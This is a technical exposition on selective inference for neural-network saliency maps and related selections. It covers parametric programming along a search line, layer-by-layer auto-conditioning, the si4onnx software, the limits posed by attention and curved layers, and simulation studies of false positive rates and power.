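The idea of working along a line comes from regression. Duy and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues had already used it implicitly for the lasso, and they credit the first explicit discussion to Section 6 of *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Liu, Markovic and Tibshirani, 2018). *Parametric Programming Approach for More Powerful and General Lasso Selective Inference* (Le Duy and Takeuchi, 2020; AISTATS 2021) built on that section with an algorithm that follows the whole line. Its first author also led the work on segmentation networks. "Parametric programming" is an older optimisation term for tracking how a problem's solution changes as one parameter varies. Duy and colleagues call their version a homotopy method.

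For the lasso, the coefficients of the selected variables are linear functions of z until z reaches what Le Duy and Takeuchi call a transition point. At that point, either a selected variable's coefficient reaches zero and the variable drops out, or the correlation between an excluded variable and the residuals reaches the penalty λ and the variable enters. With a single variable, scaled so that its squared length is 1, the coefficient is z + λ when z is below −λ, zero when z is between −λ and λ, and z − λ when z is above λ. The transition points are −λ and λ, and the lasso selects the variable when z lies outside them. Conditioning on the coefficient's sign as well would keep only one of the two outer pieces, as the over-conditioned test does in the two-pixel network.

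The alternative was to go through every combination of signs. Le Duy and Takeuchi consider this feasible for up to about 15 selected variables, which already means 32,768 polyhedra. They say their method can handle thousands because it follows the line instead.

Working on a line also makes it easier to account for several choices at once. Suppose the analyst chooses the lasso penalty by its performance on held-out validation data. Shen and colleagues find the z values that lead to the same penalty and those that lead to the same variables, then keep the values in both sets. For a class activation map of the predicted class, the search keeps only the z values at which the network predicts the same class and marks the same region.

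### Auto-conditioning

Writing down Θ for a real network is laborious because each row combines the weights of all the layers before it. The original code for segmentation networks needed new conditions whenever the architecture changed. Θ can also be very large, with more than 400 million entries for a 64 × 64 pixel image and a network with 100,000 hidden units. But the breakpoint formula uses only Θa, Θb and ψ, so there is no need to store Θ.

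Miwa and colleagues compute the breakpoints layer by layer and call this auto-conditioning. They compare it to automatic differentiation, in which software finds the derivative of a long calculation by applying a simple rule at each step. Near the current z, the value of every unit is β + γz, with an intercept β and a slope γ. Each layer passes these numbers on to the next, along with the interval [L, U] of z values on which they hold. For the input image, the intercepts are the entries of a, the slopes are the entries of b, and z has no limits yet. Each type of layer then has its own update rule:

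| Operation | New intercept and slope | Possible new limits on z |
|---|---|---|
| Affine layer with weights W and constants d | Wβ + d and Wγ | none |
| ReLU, if β + γz is positive | β and γ | −β/γ |
| ReLU, if β + γz is negative | 0 and 0 | −β/γ |
| Max-pooling, if unit w is the largest | β_w and γ_w | (βⱼ − β_w)/(γ_w − γⱼ) for every other unit j |
| Threshold τ on the saliency | no change | (τ − β)/γ |

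Convolutions and the enlargement of a saliency map count as affine layers. Each value in the last column is a value of z at which a unit switches on or off, another unit becomes the largest, or a pixel enters or leaves the region. Values above the current z are upper limits, and values below it are lower limits. A zero denominator means there is no limit. At each step, the new interval is the part of the old one that lies within all the new limits.

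For example, suppose a max-pooling layer compares two units with values 3 + z and 1 + 2z, and the current point is z = 0. The first unit is larger, so the layer passes on its intercept 3 and slope 1. The second unit's value equals the first's at z = (1 − 3)/(1 − 2) = 2, so 2 is an upper limit on z.

In the two-pixel network, we apply the rules at the observed value z = 2.4. The input has intercepts (0, 0.3) and slopes (1, 0). The hidden units receive x₁, −x₁ and x₂, so their pre-activations are z, −z and 0.3. At z = 2.4, the first and third are positive and the second is negative. The first two change sign at z = 0, which gives a lower limit of 0, and the third does not depend on z. After the ReLU step, the three values are z, 0 and 0.3, so A₁ = z and A₂ = 0.3. A₁ crosses the threshold at z = 1, which raises the lower limit to 1, so the interval is z ≥ 1.

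This is the interval used to compute the over-conditioned p-value of 0.052. An over-conditioned test needs only one such pass, at z_obs. Parametric programming repeats the pass at other points until it has covered the whole search range. A pass takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs, because every affine layer processes the intercepts and the slopes separately.

### The si4onnx package

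Miwa and colleagues implemented auto-conditioning for networks built with the deep learning library Keras. Katsuoka and colleagues describe si4onnx, a Python package that derives the inequalities from models in the ONNX file format. Users can convert models from common libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow to this format. The package supports convolutions, ReLU units and other standard operations that are linear or piecewise linear.

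The user loads a trained model, chooses a hypothesis and a threshold, and supplies the image and the noise variance. The software includes comparisons with the background, the neighbourhood and a reference image, and users can program their own. The software can't check the assumptions behind the exact p-value.

Katsuoka and colleagues demonstrate the package on a 16 × 16 image of pure noise, using CAM and the background comparison. The selective p-value is 0.43, the over-conditioned one is 0.35 and the naive one is 0.09. None of the tests rejects the null hypothesis, so this example only shows how far apart the three values can be for one image.

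The package can also process the model's output before applying the threshold. In anomaly detection, for example, a model trained on healthy scans reconstructs a normal version of a given scan. The package can then subtract the original scan from the reconstruction, take absolute values and smooth the result. The pixels above the threshold form the region. Auto-conditioning can handle these steps because subtraction and smoothing are linear, and the absolute value |u| equals ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u).

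si4onnx can use sicore, a more general Python package for selective inference, for parallel computing. According to the documentation of the *sicore package*, the user provides a function that takes a, b and z and returns the selection at that point and intervals on which the selection stays the same. The search does not depend on the procedure being a neural network, so the same code can work for the lasso, a segmentation network or any other procedure with such a function.

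### Where the computation departs from the theorem

The theorem covers the whole line, but the program searches only a finite range. According to *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, earlier studies searched from −20 to 20 standard deviations of the test statistic. A normal variable falls outside this range with probability below 10⁻⁸⁸.

As long as the range includes both z_obs and −z_obs, every value outside it is more extreme than the observed one. Leaving those values out can only make the p-value too small, and the error is at most the probability outside the range divided by the probability of the part of Z already found. In the two-pixel example, the error is below 10⁻⁸⁷. *Bounded P-values* gives lower and upper bounds on the p-value for any partly searched line, which also let a program stop early.

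A fixed search range can fail when the effect is strong. Suppose a region of 1,000 pixels is brighter than a much larger background by one standard deviation of the noise. The standard deviation of the difference in averages is about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032, so the observed difference is about 32 of these standard deviations from zero. A search from −20 to 20 standard deviations does not reach it. Extending the range to, say, ten standard deviations beyond the observed value on both sides of zero avoids the problem.

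For the χ statistic of the global null, the earlier studies searched from 0 to 100. Under the null hypothesis and without truncation, this statistic is typically close to √m for a region of m pixels. The range is wide enough for Miwa and colleagues' simulated images, which had at most 4,096 pixels. But for a region of 10,000 pixels, the distribution would be centred near 100, and about half of it would lie outside the search range.

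The other departure is the small step past each breakpoint. At a breakpoint, a pre-activation is exactly zero or a saliency value is exactly τ. If the program ran the network there, it could get the old inequalities and find the same breakpoint again. The default step in sicore is 10⁻⁶. The search can skip an entire interval that is shorter than the step, but it leaves no other gaps, because auto-conditioning calculates both ends of each interval it finds. If the test statistic has a standard deviation of 1, a skipped interval has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁷. Skipped intervals would matter only if there were a great many of them or if Z itself had a very small probability.

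Making the step much smaller would not solve the problem, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, which many trained networks use, adding 10⁻⁶ to 40 gives 40. The search would then stay in the same interval forever, and sicore has a specific error message for such infinite loops.

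## Which networks, saliency maps and hidden units the method covers

The search along the line requires every number that decides the selection to be an affine function of z between neighbouring breakpoints. This holds if each layer is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many polyhedra and the layer is a single affine function on each. Miwa and colleagues point out that chaining such layers, or joining their outputs, gives another piecewise affine function, so it is enough to check each layer separately.

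### Layers

Convolutions, fully connected layers and upsampling are affine everywhere, so they never create a breakpoint. The same is true of average pooling, skip connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one's), and batch normalisation in a trained network, which shifts and rescales each feature map by stored constants. ReLU and max-pooling are piecewise affine. So is leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Its breakpoints are in the same place as ReLU's, but its output still changes slightly as a negative input changes.

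These operations cover many image classifiers as well as U-Net, a common segmentation network that Katsuoka and colleagues use as one of their examples for si4onnx. The max-pooling inequalities printed in the paper by Duy and colleagues are reversed, and would make the chosen number the smallest instead of the largest. The appendix to Miwa and colleagues' paper has the correct inequalities.

The method still works when the last step of a network is a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), even though the sigmoid is curved. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, σ(u) ≥ t is the same condition as u ≥ log(t/(1 − t)). This new threshold is the logit of t, which is 0 for t = 0.5 and about 2.2 for t = 0.9. The si4onnx package converts the threshold automatically, so the analyst can specify it as a probability.

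Softmax is the usual last step when there are more than two classes. It turns the scores u₁, …, u_C into probabilities by dividing each exp(u_c) by the sum of all of them. Duy and colleagues list softmax as unsupported, because approximating it by affine pieces is difficult in several dimensions. At the output, however, an approximation is unnecessary. If each pixel gets the label with the highest probability, only the order of the scores matters, and linear inequalities describe that order. If the region consists of pixels where class c has a probability of at least t, the condition is

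Σ exp(u_j − u_c) ≤ (1 − t)/t, summed over all classes j other than c.

Between breakpoints, every exponent is affine in z, so the left side is convex in z. The condition therefore holds on a single interval or not at all, and a program can find the interval's ends numerically. Duy and colleagues do not make this argument, but it holds in their setting without further assumptions.

Inside the network, curved functions are a real obstacle because later layers add up their outputs. For hidden sigmoid and tanh units, Duy and colleagues replace the curve with three straight pieces:

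| Function | Left piece | Middle piece | Right piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 0 for x < −4 | x/8 + 1/2 | 1 for x > 4 |
| tanh | −1 for x < −2 | x/2 | 1 for x > 2 |

These approximations are crude. At zero, each has half the slope of the function it approximates. The largest error is about 0.13 for the sigmoid (near x = ±1.8) and about 0.27 for tanh (near x = ±0.9). More pieces would reduce the error but add breakpoints.

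The resulting p-value is exact only if the approximated network also selects the region. Suppose the saliency of a single pixel with brightness x is σ(x), and τ = 0.8. The true sigmoid marks the pixel when x ≥ 1.39, and the three-piece linear version when x ≥ 2.4. If the noise has variance 1 and we observe x = 2.5, the p-value is 0.075 with the first truncation region and 0.76 with the second. If we observed x = 2, the original network would mark the pixel, but the value would lie outside the second region. In this example, we could avoid the approximation by using the logit to convert the threshold on σ(x) into one on x, but this doesn't work for units deep inside a network. The safe course is to replace the sigmoid with the piecewise-linear version in the network itself, check that the network still performs well, and use it for both selection and inference.

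Some common layers are not piecewise affine. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the current input, and on the search line that standard deviation is the square root of a quadratic function of z. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has no linear pieces. Both are standard in transformers, whose attention layers pose a larger problem.

### Saliency maps

Miwa and colleagues test regions from CAM and say that their method also applies to other saliency maps. Whether it applies to a particular map can be checked by calculation. In the table, only the entry for plain CAM comes from their paper. The other entries are derived from the geometry of activation regions and are not published theorems. These derivations assume a piecewise affine network and a class score S(x) taken before any softmax.

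| Saliency map | Between breakpoints | At the border of an activation region | Threshold condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | affine | no jump | linear in z |
| CAM after min–max normalisation | ratio of affine functions | no jump | linear in z |
| occlusion (fall in score when a patch is blanked out) | affine | no jump | linear in z |
| Grad-CAM | affine, negative values set to 0 | can jump | linear in z |
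| gradient times input | affine | can jump | linear in z |
| plain gradient | constant | can jump | does not involve z |
| integrated gradients, finite sum | affine | can jump | linear in z |
| integrated gradients, exact | rational | usually no jump | polynomial in z |

Min–max normalisation rescales a map so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. The rescaled value of pixel i is (Aᵢ − A_min)/(A_max − A_min), which is no longer affine. But the condition that it is at least τ becomes

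Aᵢ ≥ (1 − τ)A_min + τA_max.

With min-max normalisation, the condition that a pixel reaches the threshold τ is a linear inequality once we fix which pixels have the smallest and largest values. If the map runs from 2 to 10 and τ = 0.8, a pixel needs an original value of at least 8.4. The selection event is still a union of polyhedra, with extra inequalities that keep the same two pixels as the minimum and maximum. Katsuoka and colleagues offer normalisation as an option in si4onnx and use it in their CAM examples.

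Grad-CAM extends CAM to networks without CAM's special ending. It weights each feature map by the average derivative of the class score with respect to that map's values, adds up the weighted maps and applies a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. In a piecewise affine network these derivatives are constant within an activation region, so the map is affine there except for the final ReLU. At the region's border the derivatives can change abruptly, so the map can jump. For a network with CAM's ending, the derivatives are the class weights w₁, …, w_K, so Grad-CAM equals CAM with its negative values set to zero and has no jumps.

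The plain gradient assigns each pixel the derivative of S with respect to its brightness, usually as an absolute value. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the brightness. For the one-pixel network from earlier, with score S(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 2), the derivative is −1 for negative x, 1 between 0 and 2, and 2 above 2. Gradient times input is therefore x just below 2 and 2x just above it, so it jumps from 2 to 4 at x = 2, although the score is continuous there.

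The test remains valid when saliency jumps, because the threshold condition is still linear within each activation region. A jump can move a pixel into or out of the salient region without its saliency ever equaling τ, but the search detects such changes because it recomputes the map after every breakpoint.

Gradient-based saliency maps may reduce the test's power. In a large network, the gradient can change at almost every breakpoint, and one pixel crossing the threshold is enough to change the selected region. The truncation region may then be little longer than the single interval used by the over-conditioned test, even though parametric programming has searched the whole line.

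### Integrated gradients and rational functions

Integrated gradients is a saliency method that averages the derivative over a straight path from a baseline image, often all black, to the observed image. With a baseline of zero, the saliency of pixel i is

Iᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂xᵢ)(tx) dt.

The path crosses activation regions, and the derivative is constant within each. The integral is therefore a sum of constants multiplied by the lengths of the path segments. A border has an equation of the form θᵀx + ψ = 0, so the path to x(z) = a + bz crosses it at

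t = −ψ/(θᵀa + θᵀb z).

This is a ratio, so the saliency is a rational function of z, meaning a ratio of two polynomials.

Take two pixels and the score S(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the search line be x(z) = (z, 1). For positive z, the unit switches on at t = 1/(z + 1), after which both derivatives are 1. The saliency of pixel 1 is

z(1 − 1/(z + 1)) = z²/(z + 1).

With τ = 0.5, the network marks pixel 1 when 2z² ≥ z + 1, which for positive z means z ≥ 1. This condition is quadratic even though the path crosses only one border. A path that crosses R borders can give a polynomial of degree R + 1, and R can be in the hundreds.

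Programs usually replace the integral with an average over a fixed number of points on the path. With five equally spaced points, t = 0.2, 0.4, …, 1, the network in the example marks pixel 1 from z = 5/6 instead of z = 1. The average is easier to test than the integral because each of the five scaled images is affine in z. Auto-conditioning therefore applies to all five, and the map stays affine until one of them crosses a border. If the program selected the region with the five-point average, a test that uses the same average is exact because it conditions on the actual selection rule. A test based on the true integral would condition on the wrong event.

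Katsuoka and colleagues' 2026 paper on rationally expressible algorithms provides a general method for rules that do lead to polynomials. An algorithm is rationally expressible if it is deterministic, always terminates, calculates using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and makes every decision by comparing calculated quantities. Their software, AutoSI, runs the algorithm on x(z) and stores each quantity as a numerator and a denominator, both polynomials in z. A comparison g(z) > h(z) then becomes a condition on the sign of g(z) − h(z), which can change only where the numerator or denominator of this difference is zero. AutoSI computes these zeros numerically and takes the nearest one above the current z as the next breakpoint. The search then continues as before.

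The polynomials have degree 1 for the lasso with a fixed penalty, 2 for k-means clustering, and 4K for the lasso with a penalty chosen by K-fold cross-validation of R². ReLU networks also belong to the class, with degree 1, and so do exact integrated gradients. But Katsuoka and colleagues demonstrate AutoSI only on feature selection in regression, and zeros of polynomials with degrees in the hundreds can be very sensitive to rounding errors. For integrated gradients, the finite sum is likely to remain the practical choice.

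### What attention changes

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. In an attention layer, every token i has a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kᵢ of length D, each computed by a linear step. The weight that token i gives to token j is

exp(qᵢᵀkⱼ/√D) / Σₗ exp(qᵢᵀkₗ/√D).

Attention applies a softmax in the middle of the network. Even if the queries and keys are affine in z, their product is quadratic, and the exponential of a quadratic function is neither affine nor rational. No activation regions exist on which an attention map is affine, so auto-conditioning does not apply. AutoSI does not cover attention either, because its function class excludes exponentials.

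Without the softmax, the attention weights would be polynomial, but each layer would triple the degree because it multiplies queries, keys and values. After eight layers, the degree would be 3⁸ = 6,561.

The proof that the selective p-value is uniform holds for any shape of Z, so attention changes only how a program can calculate Z. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) computes Z with an adaptive grid.

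To compute their attention map, they average each layer's attention weight matrices over the parallel attention units (heads), add the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiply the resulting matrices across all layers. The product gives how strongly each patch contributes to the class token, an extra token that collects information for the prediction. They then enlarge these values to the size of the image, apply min–max normalisation, select the pixels above τ, and compare the average brightness of those pixels with that of the background.

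The program moves along the search line and chooses each step based on how far the pixels' scores are from the threshold τ. A pixel whose score is 0.03 above τ and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of z must stay above τ for at least the next 0.06 units. If the transformer marks M at the current point, the program moves by the shortest such distance over all pixels, because the region stays the same until the first pixel crosses τ. If the transformer marks a different region, the program considers only the pixels on the wrong side of τ and moves by the longest distance, because M cannot reappear until all of them have crossed back. In the experiments, the steps are at least 10⁻⁴ and at most 0.2 standard deviations of the test statistic. The search extends ten standard deviations beyond the observed value on both sides of zero.

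Shiraishi and colleagues prove that the error in the p-value is of order ε + exp(−S²/2), where ε is the smallest step and the search runs from −S to S. The computed p-value therefore approaches the exact one as the steps get finer and the range gets wider. The proof assumes that the scores cross τ a finite number of times and never touch it without crossing, and that the program has a bound on how fast each score can change. The theorem gives no numerical bound for a particular image, because the constant in the error bound depends on how often and how steeply the scores cross τ.

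The assumption about the rate of change is the weak point. Nobody knows the true maximum rate for a trained transformer, so Shiraishi and colleagues estimate it, and if their estimate is too low, the program can skip a short interval where the region changes. They set the maximum rate to 1 within 0.1 of the observed value. Farther away, they use ten times the slope at the current point and ignore pixels whose scores are moving away from τ. A function with values between 0 and 1 can be arbitrarily steep. For example, σ(100z) has a slope of 25 at zero. The fact that the scores lie in that range therefore doesn't support their claim that a maximum rate of 1 is highly conservative.

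They acknowledge that their rules may fail for some complex transformers, which would need a finer grid. For a transformer, then, the selective p-value has an exact definition, but the program only approximates it, with no guaranteed bound on the error in practice.

Mizui and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shiraishi and colleagues on the same subject. They also cite a 2025 paper by Nishino and colleagues that extends selective inference to saliency maps of graph neural networks. These networks process data attached to the nodes of a graph, such as measurements from connected sensors.

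The basic graph network fits the polyhedral scheme well. Each layer computes a weighted sum of the values of each node's neighbours, then applies a ReLU. If the graph and the weights are fixed, this sum is affine, and the set of salient nodes replaces the salient region. If the analyst builds the graph from the noisy measurements, for example by linking nodes with similar values, the choice of links becomes part of the selection event. Graph networks that weight neighbours by attention have the same difficulty as transformers.

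### Hidden units

Selecting hidden units is no harder than selecting pixels. An analyst might pick the units in one layer whose activation is at least τ, or the ten most active ones. Within an activation region, every activation is affine in x, so both rules give linear inequalities, and the selection event is again a union of polyhedra. The method of Miwa and colleagues extends to any internal node in this sense, but deciding what to test about a selected unit is harder.

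One way to test a hidden unit is to compare the average brightness of the pixels it depends on with that of the rest of the image. In a convolutional network, these pixels form a fixed patch called the unit's receptive field, so the test direction η depends only on which unit the analyst selected. Parametric programming then works exactly as it does for salient regions. But the patch's average brightness may have little to do with why the unit is active. For example, a unit that detects edges can respond strongly to a patch with the same average brightness as its surroundings.

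A more specific test would use the weights that the unit gives to the pixels. Within an activation region, the unit's pre-activation is θᵀx + ψ, where the entries of θ are its local weights, so η = θ is a natural choice. For a unit in the first layer, θ is the same for every image, so this choice also causes no difficulty. In deeper layers, θ depends on which earlier units are on, so the image determines both which unit the analyst tests and the hypothesis about it.

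A small example shows the consequence. Take two pixels with independent noise of variance 1, first-layer units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer unit that adds their outputs. The analyst selects this unit if its activation is at least 2. The observed image is (2.4, 0.3), so the activation is 2.7 and the local weights are (1, 1). The null hypothesis is s₁ + s₂ = 0, the test statistic T = X₁ + X₂ has variance 2, and the search line is

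x(z) = (1.05 + z/2, −1.05 + z/2).

The analyst would select the unit for every z from 1.9 upwards. But pixel 2 is positive only when z is above 2.1. Between 1.9 and 2.1 the local weights are (1, 0), and the analyst would have tested s₁ = 0 instead. The truncation region for the hypothesis s₁ + s₂ = 0 must therefore start at 2.1:

| Conditioning on | Truncation region | p-value | Rejections at the 5% level when s₁ + s₂ = 0 |
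|---|---|---|---|
| the selected unit only | z ≥ 1.9 | 0.0281/0.0896 = 0.31 | 6.5% |
| the selected unit and its local weights | z ≥ 2.1 | 0.0281/0.0688 = 0.41 | 5% |

The last column refers to images on this line for which the analyst would test s₁ + s₂ = 0. Conditioning only on the selected unit gives too many false positives, because it includes images that would have led to a different hypothesis.

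Fixing the local weights is less restrictive than fixing the whole activation pattern, because only the units that feed into the selected one matter, and not always all of them. For example, if a second-layer unit is off, the states of first-layer units that act only through it have no effect on θ. Still, hundreds of earlier units may feed into a unit deep in a network, and almost any change in their states would change θ. A test that fixes the local weights of such a unit would probably lose much of its power, for the same reason as the over-conditioned test. If the layers have constants, the analyst also has to fix ψ whenever the hypothesis involves it, as in θᵀs + ψ = 0.

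Even in a valid test of this kind, the null hypothesis can be true when the unit responds to the noise-free image. Suppose the true signal in the example is (1, −1). Then s₁ + s₂ = 0, so the null hypothesis is true, but the unit's activation for the noise-free image is ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. This can happen because the local weights belong to the activation region of the observed image, and the noise-free image may lie in a different one. Testing the unit's actual response to the signal would avoid this problem, but that response is not a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, so the truncated normal calculation does not apply.

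None of the neural-network papers discussed so far tests a deep unit's local weights. They use internal quantities to make the selection and then test averages of the input.

### Clusters in a latent space

Mizui and colleagues apply the same approach to clusters. Their data are a table of N samples and D features, such as cells and the activity of their genes. A ReLU encoder, trained on other data, turns each sample into a short code, and the k-means algorithm groups the samples by their codes. The null hypothesis is that the true average of input feature j is the same in clusters C₁ and C₂. The test direction has weight 1/|C₁| for feature j of every sample in C₁, −1/|C₂| for feature j of every sample in C₂, and 0 elsewhere, where |C₁| and |C₂| are the numbers of samples in the two clusters.

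This choice avoids the problem with hidden units because η is fixed once we fix the clusters and the feature, whatever the encoder's activation pattern. However, the analyst can learn from the test only whether the clusters differ in feature j, not whether the encoder used that feature to form them.

Each point on the search line is now a whole data set. If the noise is independent with equal variance, increasing z by 1 raises feature j by |C₂|/(|C₁| + |C₂|) in every sample of C₁ and lowers it by |C₁|/(|C₁| + |C₂|) in every sample of C₂. All other entries of the table stay the same, so the codes of samples in other clusters do not change. The codes of samples in C₁ and C₂ can change in every coordinate, because each coordinate combines many features.

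Between breakpoints of the encoder, every code is affine in z. The quadratic conditions come from k-means, which alternates between two steps. It assigns each sample to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of the codes assigned to it. For a code ζ and two centres m₁ and m₂, the assignment depends on the sign of

‖ζ − m₁‖² − ‖ζ − m₂‖² = −2ζᵀ(m₁ − m₂) + ‖m₁‖² − ‖m₂‖².

This expression is quadratic in z because the centres are averages of codes, so they vary with z too, and the expression contains products of these varying terms. If the centres were fixed, it would be affine in ζ and therefore in z.

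A quadratic condition can hold on two separate intervals of the line, whereas an activation pattern always corresponds to a single interval. For example, suppose a sample's one-dimensional code stays at 0, the first cluster's centre is at z and the second's is at 2. The sample belongs to the second cluster when z² ≥ 4, which means z ≤ −2 or z ≥ 2.

Mizui and colleagues handle this by working with one interval at a time. At the current z, they run the encoder and k-means and record the activation pattern and the cluster assignments at every iteration. Auto-conditioning gives the interval on which the activation pattern stays the same, and the roots of the quadratic expressions give the interval around z on which every assignment stays the same. Both stay the same where the two intervals overlap, so the program adds the overlap to Z if the final clusters match the observed ones. The search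 then continues along the line, so it also finds any separate stretch where the same assignments occur again.

The truncation region therefore depends on the final clusters, not on the path k-means took to reach them. Conditioning on the whole sequence of assignments would also be valid but would be another form of over-conditioning. The program must use the same starting centres, number of clusters, stopping rule and treatment of ties at every point on the line. If an analyst tries several starting points and keeps the best clustering, the selection event must also include the comparison between the runs.

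## Evidence from simulated data

In theory, a selective test at the 5% level rejects exactly 5% of true null hypotheses. An implementation can deviate from this rate because of a coding error, a search range that is too short or, for a vision transformer, a grid that is too coarse. Real images are little help in finding such errors because their true signal is unknown, so nobody can tell which null hypotheses are true.

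In a simulation, the researcher sets the signal. If every pixel has a true brightness of 0, the average signal is the same in every region. The null hypothesis is then true whichever region the network marks, so every rejection is a false positive.

### Tests on pure noise

Five papers on neural networks run this check with normal noise. The last column of the table shows each check's precision as the standard error of the observed rejection rate when the true rate is 5%. For N trials, this standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/N).

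| Study | What the procedure selects | Size of each image or data set | Trials per setting | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duy and colleagues, main test | segmented object | 16 to 1,024 pixels | 120 | 0.020 |
| Duy and colleagues, larger test | segmented object | 16, 64 and 256 pixels | 12,000 | 0.002 |
| Miwa and colleagues | salient region from CAM | 64 to 4,096 pixels | 1,000 | 0.007 |
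| Shiraishi and colleagues | region from an attention map | 64 to 4,096 pixels | 1,000 | 0.007 |
| Katsuoka and colleagues | regions from three networks | 256 pixels | 500 | 0.010 |
| Mizui and colleagues | clusters in a latent space | 100 to 500 samples, 250 to 1,000 features | 10,000 | 0.002 |

Duy and colleagues use a small segmentation network with a convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters, a max-pooling layer, an upsampling layer and a final convolution that gives one number per pixel. They report that the naive test's false positive rate exceeded the 5% level, while the rates of the selective and over-conditioned tests did not.

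With only 120 images, this check could easily miss a moderately inflated false positive rate. A valid test produces six rejections on average, and anything from two to ten is within two standard errors of that. A faulty test with a true rejection rate of 8% would also fall in this range in about 63% of such experiments. The larger test can detect much smaller errors. Its selective p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be under the null hypothesis, and its naive p-values were not. However, it leaves out the largest images, so the evidence for segmentation at 1,024 pixels comes from 120 trials.

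Miwa and colleagues gave each noise image its own reference image, also pure noise, and tested both the mean null, with threshold τ = 0, and the global null, with τ = 5. In both cases, the naive test failed to keep the false positive rate to the 5% level. The selective and over-conditioned tests kept to it, and so did the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the naive p-value by the number of regions the network could have marked.

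The simulation in the si4onnx paper covers more kinds of network. Katsuoka and colleagues pair each of three networks with a different comparison:

- a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, with the background comparison
- a U-Net with the neighbourhood comparison
- a CAM network with the reference comparison

The paper presents the results as Q–Q plots of the sorted p-values against the values expected from a uniform distribution. The selective p-values follow the diagonal for all three networks, and the naive ones depart from it. With 500 p-values, even those from a valid test can stray from the diagonal by up to about 0.06, so the plots would reveal a large error but not a small one.

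For these networks, the proof guarantees the false positive rate, so the simulations mainly confirm that the programs work. The vision transformer's program only approximates the truncation region, so simulation is the main evidence that its test is valid in practice.

Shiraishi and colleagues trained their transformers on 1,000 noise images and 1,000 images with a bright patch, then tested them on new noise. They varied the image size and used four architectures, from "small" to "huge". The selective test kept its false positive rate within 5% in every setting, but the naive test and a permutation test, which compares the image with shuffled copies, did not. This supports their rules for choosing the grid, but only on noise. The attention scores for a photograph or a scan could change more abruptly along the search line.

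Shiraishi and colleagues repeated the check with correlated noise, giving the test the correct covariance matrix. The correlation between pixels i and j was 0.5 to the power |i − j|. If the pixels are numbered row by row, as is usual, neighbours in the same row have a correlation of 0.5. But in a 16 × 16 image, a pixel and the one directly below it are 16 places apart, so their correlation is only about 0.00002. Real image noise is often correlated in both directions, so the simulated noise may be unrealistic, but the experiment does confirm that the program handles a covariance matrix that isn't diagonal.

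The most demanding check is the one for clusters. Mizui and colleagues generated tables of pure noise, passed each sample through a trained encoder, and divided the codes into three clusters with k-means. For each table, they picked two clusters and one feature at random and tested the difference between the clusters in that feature. They varied the number of samples with the number of features fixed at 500, and the number of features with the number of samples fixed at 200. The encoders had one or two hidden layers, depending on the number of features, and produced codes of 128 numbers. With 10,000 trials per setting, a true false positive rate of 8% would be about 14 standard errors above 5%.

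The naive test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in all eight settings. According to Mizui and colleagues, the selective test's rate stayed below 5% in all eight. That would be slightly odd for an exact test, whose observed rate should be above 5% about half the time, because the chance of eight rates all falling below it is about 0.4%. They may mean that no rate was noticeably too high. If the rates really were all below 5%, the program would be slightly conservative, which is a much smaller problem than too many false positives.

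### Power

To test whether searching the whole line is worth the effort, the researchers added a real difference to the data and counted how often each test found it. Simulations of pure noise cannot show this, because the over-conditioned test is also valid.

| Study | Strength of the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duy and colleagues | true difference of 0.5 to 2 between object and background | full search above over-conditioning |
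| Miwa and colleagues | patch with brightness 1 to 4 | full search above over-conditioning, Bonferroni lowest |
| Katsuoka and colleagues | patch with brightness 3 | full search above Bonferroni |
| Shiraishi and colleagues | patch with brightness 1 to 4 | adaptive grid far above Bonferroni |
| Mizui and colleagues | cluster centres 10 to 60 apart | full search above over-conditioning and Bonferroni |

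The first four studies used images of 256 pixels, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The full search ranked first in every comparison that included it. Only Miwa and colleagues explicitly rank all three tests, and they place over-conditioning second.

A test needs little power to beat the Bonferroni correction. An image of 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ possible regions, so the correction rejects only if the naive p-value is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁹, which requires a difference of nearly 19 standard errors. In the si4onnx simulation, the bright patch is three standard deviations brighter than its surroundings. It is a square about a third as wide as the image, or roughly 5 × 5 pixels. Even if a network marked this patch exactly, the expected difference from the background would be only 3/0.21 ≈ 14 standard errors, so the Bonferroni correction would almost never reject.

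In their simulations, Duy and colleagues found that the truncation region was shorter for the over-conditioned test than for the full search, which explains why the over-conditioned test had less power. Their estimates of power are rough, since an estimate of 50% from 120 images has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

The clustering experiment shows how restrictive over-conditioning can be. The data have 200 samples with 500 features each, and the encoder has 256 ReLU units for each sample, or 51,200 in total. The over-conditioned test holds all of these units fixed, along with every intermediate cluster assignment that k-means makes.

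The distances between cluster centres in that experiment are spread over 500 features, so the difference in any one feature is much smaller. At a distance of 10, two centres differ by about 10/√500 ≈ 0.45 in a typical feature, and at 60 by about 2.7, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst knew the true clusters, with about 67 samples in each, an ordinary test would reject for about 48% of randomly chosen features at a distance of 10 and about 90% at 60. The rate stays below 100% because the centres hardly differ in some features. These figures are a rough ceiling for the selective test. By the same calculation, the Bonferroni correction, which here allows for 3²⁰⁰ possible cluster assignments, would reject for only about 18% of features even at a distance of 60.

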